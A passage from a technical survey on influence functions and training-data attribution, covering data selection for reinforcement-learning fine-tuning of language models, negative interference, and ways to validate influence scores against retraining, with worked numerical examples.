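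$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A_k}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\nabla_\theta\,\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}{\pi_0(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $T_k$ is the length of answer $k$, and $x_{k,t}$ is the token written in state $s_{k,t}$. This keeps the weights manageable but introduces bias, because it ignores changes in which partial answers the model reaches.

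The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a pool of 47,000 problems. The validation problems came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the researchers left them out of the test results. The table shows average accuracy on the two benchmarks:

| Training prompts | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 69.4% |
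| Random tenth, redrawn each phase | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Top tenth by influence, chosen once | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Top tenth by influence, chosen again each phase | 69.5% | 70.3% |

Both the scores and the repeated selection seem to help. The final gain over training on all the prompts came entirely from GSM8K, and accuracy on MATH was slightly lower. On four benchmarks with no validation problems, average accuracy rose from 27.1% to 29.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points on its target benchmarks, and a small model already trained to reason gained 0.8.

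Zhu and colleagues report that training on all the prompts took 2.66 times as many steps as their method, and about 2.2 times as long once they counted the time spent scoring. The time figure doesn't include generating the initial answers. At eight answers per prompt, the number used in training, this would require generating as many answers as in about 370 training steps.

### Stale answers and gradient length

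To check the old answers, Zhu and colleagues computed gradients for 50 problems after 200 training steps, once with the old answers and once with new ones. The two gradients had a cosine above 0.6 for 40 of the problems. However, the method depends on rankings, which agreed much less. When each set of gradients was used to pick the 10% of problems most similar to a given problem, only 29% of the picks matched, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Later phases used the same old answers after the model had changed further.

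Using old answers also leaves many prompts without a score. If the original model's answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, their advantages are zero and so is the estimated gradient. Only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts remained for the small model. A problem that was too hard at first stays unscored even after the model begins to solve it.

Zhu and colleagues use the cosine because the length of a gradient depends on the length of the answers and on how often they are correct. For example, if token gradients point in unrelated directions, the average over 100 tokens is about four times as long as the average over 1,600, so a dot product would favour prompts with short answers. But the cosine also discards real differences in effect. A prompt with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the validation gradient ranks above a prompt with a length of 10 and a cosine of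 0.5, although an ordinary update on the second would improve the validation result more than five times as much.

The choice of validation problems also affects which prompts rank highest. With GSM8K as the validation set, GSM8K problems made up 71% of the 100 highest-ranked prompts at the start and 99% by the fifth selection. The selected prompts were also less varied than random ones. This selection is useful to someone who only wants to improve on GSM8K, but it doesn't show that the other problems are less valuable in general.

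### Dropping answers that conflict with worked solutions

Shu and colleagues' method, I-PPO, scores answers just after the model writes them, so they are never stale. In each round, the model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions. The algorithm then computes two kinds of gradient. The validation gradient, $\bar g_{\text{val}}$, comes from the ordinary supervised loss on a set of worked solutions that people prefer. Each answer's gradient, $g_i$, comes from its PPO loss. The score is the product

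$$I_i = g_i^\top \bar g_{\text{val}}.$$

The algorithm discards answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores, scaled so that the average weight is 1. PPO then trains on them as usual. Gradient length affects the weights of the remaining answers but not which answers are discarded, because it can't change the sign of a score.

They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. The table shows the percentage of all generated answers that were correct on GSM8K:

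| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3-4B | 65.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

The chance that at least one of eight answers was correct rose by only 0.3 to 2.8 points over PPO. The models therefore mostly became more consistent at problems they could already solve. In the main comparisons, 36 of 45 improvements were statistically significant. The standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they apparently don't account for differences between training runs.

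Scoring took 0.12 seconds per answer, or about a minute per round, which made early rounds slower than those of ordinary PPO. Later rounds were faster because more answers had negative scores, and training stopped once no answers had positive scores. Shu and colleagues report that training took significantly less time overall.

Randomly discarding half of the answers gave worse results, so the gain doesn't come just from using less data. But I-PPO also uses worked solutions throughout training, and plain PPO doesn't. A fairer baseline would be PPO with an added supervised loss on the same solutions.

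### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Rewarding the final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning. In one of Shu and colleagues' examples, a customer pays $12 for a sandwich, a salad and a drink, and the model must find the price of the drink. The model adds $7 for the sandwich to $3 for the salad, but calls the $10 total the cost of the drink and salad. It then subtracts 12 from 10, gets −$2 for the drink, and answers 2. The answer is correct and earns the full reward, but its influence score is negative.

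To see whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4o label the reasoning in the correct answers. The table gives the results for mathematics. "Bad steps" combines broken logic with steps that make no sense.

| Model | Bad steps, negative scores | Bad steps, positive scores | Skipped steps, negative scores | Skipped steps, positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 10.8% | 3.6% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
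| Gemma-2-2B | 4.0% | 1.8% | 28.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7% | 0.6% | 25.7% | 13.1% |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9% | 0.6% | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.2% | 0.8% | 27.3% | 11.4% |

Bad steps were two to three times as common among answers with negative scores, so the scores carry some information about reasoning that the reward lacks. They are still a poor detector of bad reasoning, because between 59% and 75% of the correct answers with negative scores had sound reasoning according to the labels.

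Most of the flagged problems were skipped steps, which Shu and colleagues count as unfaithful reasoning. One answer says that a shop with 14 cats and three dogs for every two cats has 21 dogs. The answer is brief, but nothing suggests that the model reached it in some other way. The validation solutions spell out their steps, so the method may just favour answers in the same style. Repeating the experiment with shorter but equally correct validation solutions would test this.

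The labels are also imperfect. People agreed with GPT-4o on 93 of 100 answers, and in three of the four disagreements shown, GPT-4o faulted reasoning that people considered correct. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a difference between the two groups. But if GPT-4o is also more likely to accept answers with explicit steps, its errors could exaggerate the difference.

### How learning one problem affects another

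Training on one problem can make a model worse at another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, start from the effect of a single update. If the model trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^\top\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $y$ has a positive advantage and the two gradients point in opposing directions, $y'$ becomes less likely. If $y'$ is a correct solution, the researchers call this *negative interference*.

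They trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. To avoid computing all these products, they tracked the probabilities of solutions that the original model had written. The correct ones became less likely as training progressed. Average accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising, but *Pass@256*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, fell below the original model's after about 300 steps.

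Training can raise average accuracy while making a hard problem less likely to be solved, even in many attempts. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 90% to 99% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 46% to about 50%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

The model's success rate on the weaker problem is then unlikely to recover. At a success rate of 2%, all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong 85% of the time, and in those cases the model learns nothing from the problem. At 0.1%, this happens 99% of the time. Most of the learning signal therefore comes from problems the model already solves often, and interference from them can make the other problems even harder.

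A lower probability for one old solution doesn't prove that the model has got worse at the problem, since the model may now solve it another way. Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of saved models and found that Pass@128 fell more when interference was stronger. That supports their explanation, although some other change during training could have caused both the interference and the falls.

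The remedy was to train only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and to add a penalty for forgetting the original model's solutions. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a Pass@256 of 66.9%. GRPO lowered it to 60.7%, while the new method raised it to 71.7%. The new method also had slightly higher average accuracy than GRPO.

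By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' scores for the MATH validation set favored prompts that the current model already solved most of the time. Its success rate on the 100 highest-ranked prompts rose from 75% to 87% during training. Selecting those prompts may raise average accuracy fastest, but it could also narrow the range of problems the model can solve. An analyst who cares about that range would need a different target, such as Pass@256.

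*Behavior Injection* (2025) uses a similar measure to compare ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. The preparation that most increased the estimated influence of one problem's answers on other problems also made reward grow fastest.

### Training gains and correct scores

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as how much removing an example changes the final training reward, and estimates it with a first-order approximation. The paper describes its method, RFT-Inf, as the first influence estimator designed for reinforcement learning data, although Hiraoka and colleagues published one in 2023.

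*Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by part of the same team, introduces DIEM, a method that scores each sample against the total gradient of its own batch and needs no validation set. DIEM then chooses weights that maximize the weighted sum of these scores while keeping the length of the total gradient unchanged. In four models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than with GRPO, and in a speed test training took 71.2 hours instead of 70.3. The weights shifted from easier to harder problems during training.

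However, the published formulas imply that every sample should get the same weight. Let $g$ be the original total gradient and $g_w$ the reweighted one. The weighted sum of the scores is $\eta\,g^\top g_w$. With the length of $g_w$ fixed, this is largest when $g_w$ equals $g$. Unless some samples' gradients are combinations of others, that happens only when every weight is 1, which is ordinary GRPO. The changing weights must therefore come from something else, such as approximations in the code or numerical error.

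Better training results don't prove that influence scores are correct. The filter in *RL-IF* also reduced the number of rollouts needed, even though its scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects of retraining. A filter can help by removing noisy data, changing the size of the updates or favouring a certain style of answer, without correctly estimating the effect of leaving out a particular example.

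## Testing whether influence scores are right

A filter can improve training even if its scores are wrong, so researchers need more direct ways to test the scores. From weakest to strongest, they can read the top-ranked examples, use the scores to look for planted errors, remove the top-ranked data, compare predictions with the results of retraining on many random subsets, or retrain without chosen examples.

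### Plausible lists, planted errors and removals

Reading the highest-ranked training examples takes minutes and can expose gross mistakes, such as a ranking full of empty records. But it mostly tests whether the examples resemble the target. Park and colleagues consider such inspection subjective and unreliable, because how similar two images look doesn't fully determine how much training on one affects the model's behaviour on the other. Real influences can also look implausible. The robot trajectories that Dass and colleagues scored as most helpful usually looked like those they scored as most harmful.

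Planting errors, as Koh and Liang did by mislabelling emails, gives the analyst a known answer to check the scores against. Passing such a test shows that the scores can find that kind of error, but not that they have the right size, or even the right sign, for ordinary data. Park and colleagues add that the results may depend so much on the task's details that they are hard to compare across problems and settings.

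Removing the top-ranked data and retraining tests a prediction about the model. The analyst also has to retrain with the same number of random examples removed instead, because training on less data can help or hurt by itself. Suppose that removing the 50 top-ranked demonstrations out of 500 lowers a robot's success rate from 80% to 60%, while removing 50 random ones lowers it to 77%. The choice of demonstrations then accounts for 17 of the 20 points. This test doesn't check the scores of the other 450 demonstrations, and a method could pass it by finding a single important cluster.

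### A linear datamodeling score by hand

The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced, tests the ranking more broadly. The analyst trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and adds up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' measured results, averaged over targets if there are several.

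Suppose a method gives four demonstrations these scores, in percentage points of success: A +6, B +3, C +2 and D −2. The analyst trains a policy on each of the six possible pairs:

| Pair kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured success | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 62% | 2 |
| A, C | 8 | 2 | 70% | 1 |
| B, C | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| A, D | 4 | 4 | 58% | 4 |
| B, D | 1 | 5 | 50% | 6 |
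| C, D | 0 | 6 | 52% | 5 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences $d^2$ add up to 4. With $m = 6$ subsets, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{6\times 35} \approx 0.89.$$

Real evaluations are much larger. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, trained models on each with several random seeds, and averaged the results over as many as 2,000 targets. Five seeds per subset would require 500 training runs.

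Multiplying every score in the example by 100 would leave the correlation at 0.89, even though the predictions would be far off. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore also measures the size of the prediction errors. A rank correlation computed from sums can also understate the accuracy of a method that models joint effects. A perfect model of how A and B interact would rank the pairs correctly, but there may be no four numbers whose sums give the same ranking.

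The test also depends on how much data each subset leaves out. If each subset leaves out half of the data, both copies of a duplicated record are missing from about a quarter of the subsets. If each leaves out 1%, both are missing from about one in 10,000, so the test rarely shows the effect of removing both.

### Noise in the retrained models

Retraining without an example is the most direct check, because it measures the leave-one-out effect itself. But an analyst can do this for only a few examples, and a single example's effect is often smaller than the difference between two training runs. Suppose removing a demonstration changes a robot's success rate by 1 percentage point, while the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. Measuring the change with a standard error of half a point takes 200 training runs with the demonstration and 200 without it. *RL-IF* removed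 large groups of records because deleting one record barely changed the policy, while the environment's randomness made the retrained agents vary considerably.

Noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance caused by the random seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. If the analyst averages $R$ seeds per subset, the measured correlation is

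$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43. By this formula, even perfect influence scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For a language model trained on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was 0.19, so perfect scores would reach 0.92 with a single seed. A lower correlation on one task than on another may therefore reflect training noise more than the attribution method.

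The formula applies to the ordinary Pearson correlation, but the rank correlation behaved much the same in tests by Vary and colleagues. To correct for the noise, they train at least two models on each subset, estimate the noise from how much those models differ, and subtract its contribution. Two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score with a half to a fifth as many training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets, which made an estimate from 32 subsets as accurate as an uncorrected one from 96. They tested only supervised models, but the noise correction may be even more useful for agents that gather their own data, because this adds another source of noise.

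Averaging over seeds can hide an effect as well. Suppose every policy trained with a certain demonstration succeeds 70% of the time, but without it, half of the training runs produce policies that succeed 95% of the time and the other half 45%. The average is 70% either way, but training with the demonstration gives far more consistent results. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how an example changes the whole distribution of results. They also show that influence functions arise as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without the usual assumption that the loss is convex.

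### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Koh and Liang's reported successes came mostly from models close to logistic regression. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a wider range of networks. One, which classified iris flowers, was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, it fell to 0.51. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

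For larger image classifiers, they chose a test image, found the 40 training images with the highest scores, and retrained without each one. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Correlations also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in a small network. Weight decay did not reliably raise the correlations. On the highest-loss image, three of the five CIFAR-10 networks had higher correlations without it.

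On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, partly because of how Basu and colleagues retrained the network. To measure the effect of deleting an image, they trained the finished network for two more passes through the remaining data. The same extra training with nothing deleted lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of a single image. They suggested testing groups of images instead. An analyst can also give a copy of the network the same extra training on the full data and compare against that copy.

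### The question influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of this disagreement. They divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them reflect a different question:

1. Retraining usually starts from scratch, while an influence function describes changes to the network that already exists.
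2. Damping keeps the parameters close to their present values.
3. The network had usually not finished training, so continued training would change it even if no example were removed.

The other two are true approximation errors, which come from replacing a curve with a straight line and from calculating the inverse Hessian imprecisely. In the experiments, most of the gap came from the three differences in the question being asked.

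The question that influence functions answer more closely is what would happen if someone edited the trained network to fit one example less well while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The edited parameters are

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\hat\theta) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

This is the proximal Bregman response function that Grosse and colleagues later used for language models. $D_i$ measures how far the edited network's output on training example $i$ is from the original output. For a squared-error loss, it is proportional to the squared difference between the two outputs. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third penalizes large changes to the parameters, where $\lambda$ is here the damping strength. The objective doesn't reward improvement on the other examples, so the measured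 effect doesn't include the effect of further training.

Bae and colleagues trained each network once, then removed 20 random examples one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation of the influence estimates with three measured changes in test loss on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained network | Editing the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
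| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so we can't use the table to rank the networks by how well their scores predict retraining. The difference from the last column is much clearer.

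The edited network may be what someone needs to find mislabelled records that affect a model already in use. But an engineer who plans to delete demonstrations and retrain a robot needs to know how retraining will change its behaviour, and scores that agree closely with the edited network don't necessarily predict that.

### Training with and without a known property

*Under the Influence* tested influence scores on small language models in a way that resembles planting errors, but first checked which data had taught the model the property in question. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

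1. Separate the training sentences that contain a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. For each of these questions, check how many of the ten most influential training sentences contain the property.

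They ranked the training sentences by how much more they supported the correct test sentence than an incorrect version of it. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. The best result was 51% for both questions such as "Which girls ran?" and words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best result was 35% with a general collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. A simple word-matching search was perfect on reflexives and tied with the best influence method on questions, but did worse in the other cases.

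Of the three methods the researchers compared, a relative of EK-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and plain gradient similarity did worst overall. This supports using the Hessian, although they trained with only one random seed.

A sentence without the property may still be a correct result. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Many of the apparent misses contained related constructions like this. Retraining without them would show whether they influenced the model.

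Facts were particularly hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, and just 261 of 3,221 facts passed the third step. In the Wikipedia results, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some of these were very short fragments. The researchers suspect these fragments ranked highly because the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

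### Short windows and whole runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. They removed random 1% portions of the data, retrained, and compared the results with the influence scores. For four windows of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million parameters, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A plain gradient product at one checkpoint scored close to zero.

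The whole training run of a smaller model gave a very different result. With the size of the derivatives limited to prevent overflow, two seeds gave scores of 0.22 and 0.17. Each score came from only 12 subsets, and neither differed significantly from chance. One window of 400 steps also failed, but it used smaller batches too, so its length may not have been the only cause.

Even scores that accurately predicted the results of retraining applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple sums were over-represented among the most helpful 5% of blocks in the original run and in other runs.

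They were just as over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so local scores didn't reveal whether a type of data helped overall. To find out, Lee and colleagues removed one type at a time from a longer stretch of training and tested the model on 200 two-step problems, averaging over three seeds:

| Data removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
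| Simple sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples were indispensable, even though many of their blocks ranked among the most harmful. They were also the only data in the same format as the test, so without them the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

Deng and colleagues studied what makes such scores less accurate. Their reference was retraining that skips an example in one update and keeps the later batches the same. The table shows how well scores that follow the actual AdamW updates ranked the measured effects:

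| Model | Highest learning rate tested | Lowest learning rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected image classifier | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional image classifier | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The error of the linear approximation grows with the size of each update and builds up over later updates. The scores were therefore most accurate for examples from the last few steps, where the correlation was nearly perfect even at high learning rates.

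The team also derived a formula that estimates a score's error without retraining. In four tests, the rank correlation between the estimated and true sizes of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. The estimated error grows with the square of the parameter change that an example causes, so the examples with the largest effects may also have the largest errors. In their limitations section, they leave open whether these findings apply to reinforcement learning.

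### Two copies of one record

Scores for single examples may not add up to the effect of a group. Suppose a log has three records of the same treatment in the same state. Two are identical copies with an outcome of 1, and the third has an outcome of 0. The estimated value is the average outcome, 2/3. Removing one copy lowers it to 1/2, a change of −1/6. Two such changes add up to −1/3, but removing both copies lowers the value to 0, a change of −2/3. After one copy is removed, the other is one of two records instead of one of three, so removing it changes the average more.

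With masking, removing any one member of a group can even have no effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) uses the term *amplification* for cases where removing a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. It shows that amplification can make a method fail even when the method uses the exact individual effects. In the reverse case, *cancellation*, removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it.

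Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ be the direction in which removing example $i$ shifts the parameters. Their estimate for a group $S$ is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} u_i^\top\,\nabla f(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} u_i^\top H_f\,u_j,$$

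where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target. The first term is the usual sum of single influences. The second contains a product for every pair of examples, which is large when both examples shift the model in ways that affect the target similarly.

The corrected estimate was tested on six combinations of data and model, using groups of similar examples whose influence is especially hard to estimate with ordinary scores. Its rank correlation with the results of retraining was the highest in all six, up to 0.67 above that of the ordinary sum. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 5% of about 270,000 instructions. Average performance on seven tasks was 66.9 when the instructions were selected with the correction, 63.0 when they were selected at random and 57.3 when they were selected with ordinary influence scores. The ordinary scores probably did badly because the top-ranked examples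 were redundant. In a smaller experiment with images, the examples they ranked highest came from only a few classes.

However, the correction still assumes that the shifts in the parameters add up. In the example with three records, they don't. Take half the squared error of the estimated value as the target, and remove both copies:

| True value | Sum of single estimates | With the pair correction | Actual change in error |
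|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the copies are right) | +0.074 | +0.099 | +0.444 |
| 0 (the copies are wrong) | −0.148 | −0.123 | −0.222 |

In the first row the correction helps only slightly, and in the second it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. This is an extreme case because the group makes up two thirds of the data set. In a large data set, removing a few records changes the curvature much less, so the sum of their individual shifts is closer to the shift from removing them together. In a small log, it is safer to merge exact copies and score them as a single unit.

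### Testing policies in full runs

For a simple tabular agent, the analyst can check other methods' scores against exact replay. For most policies, the analyst has to retrain and watch the new policy act. If the score should include changes in later data, the retrained agent also has to collect that data itself.

Some methods avoid resource-intensive rollouts by scoring data against a few target demonstrations. *GUILD* (2026) does this to decide what robot data to collect next. The final test still requires complete runs because, as *CUPID* points out, success depends on many predictions in sequence.

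It also has to include enough of them. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent runs, the standard error of its measured success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 25 runs and 1.8 points with 500. The standard error of the difference between two policies is about 1.4 times as large, because both measurements are uncertain. Reliably detecting an improvement of 5 points takes roughly 1,000 runs of each policy, while detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 80.

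*CUPID* reports a gain of 40 points on its bookshelf task, with 25 runs per policy. The standard error of that gain is about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 8 points on real robots, with 150 trials per policy, but chance could easily explain it because the standard error is about 5.5 points.

More runs of the same policy don't remove the variation between training seeds. Suppose the success rates of policies trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one policy 500 times estimates the average success rate with an error of about 5.3 points. Training five policies and testing each 100 times reduces the error to about 2.9 points with the same number of test runs. Using the same starting positions for every policy can reduce it further.

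### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing top-ranked data works no better than removing random data | The scores carry little information about the outcome | Check the target and the method before using the scores as a filter |
| The linear datamodeling score is low, and models trained on the same subset differ widely | Noise from training | Train at least two models per subset and correct for the noise |
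| Scores are infinite or undefined | Derivatives grew over too many training steps | Score short windows and check each against retraining |
| Scores match retraining over a few steps but not over the whole run | Errors from the straight-line approximation build up | Shorten the window or, if training allows it, lower the learning rate |
| Scores are poor even over short windows | The formula assumes a different optimizer | Use a method that follows the actual updates |
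| Rankings change with the seed | Single effects are weak or specific to one run | Average over several models, or score types of data |
| Removing one record does nothing, but removing several does a lot | Duplicates hide one another's influence | Merge copies, or remove records one at a time and recalculate |
| The selected data are nearly all alike | The ranking ignores overlap between examples | Penalize candidates that resemble those already chosen |
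| Predictions of single actions improve but success does not | The target misses how actions combine | Choose data for task success and test in full runs |
| An improvement disappears when someone repeats the test | Too few test runs or training seeds | Train several policies and run each more often |
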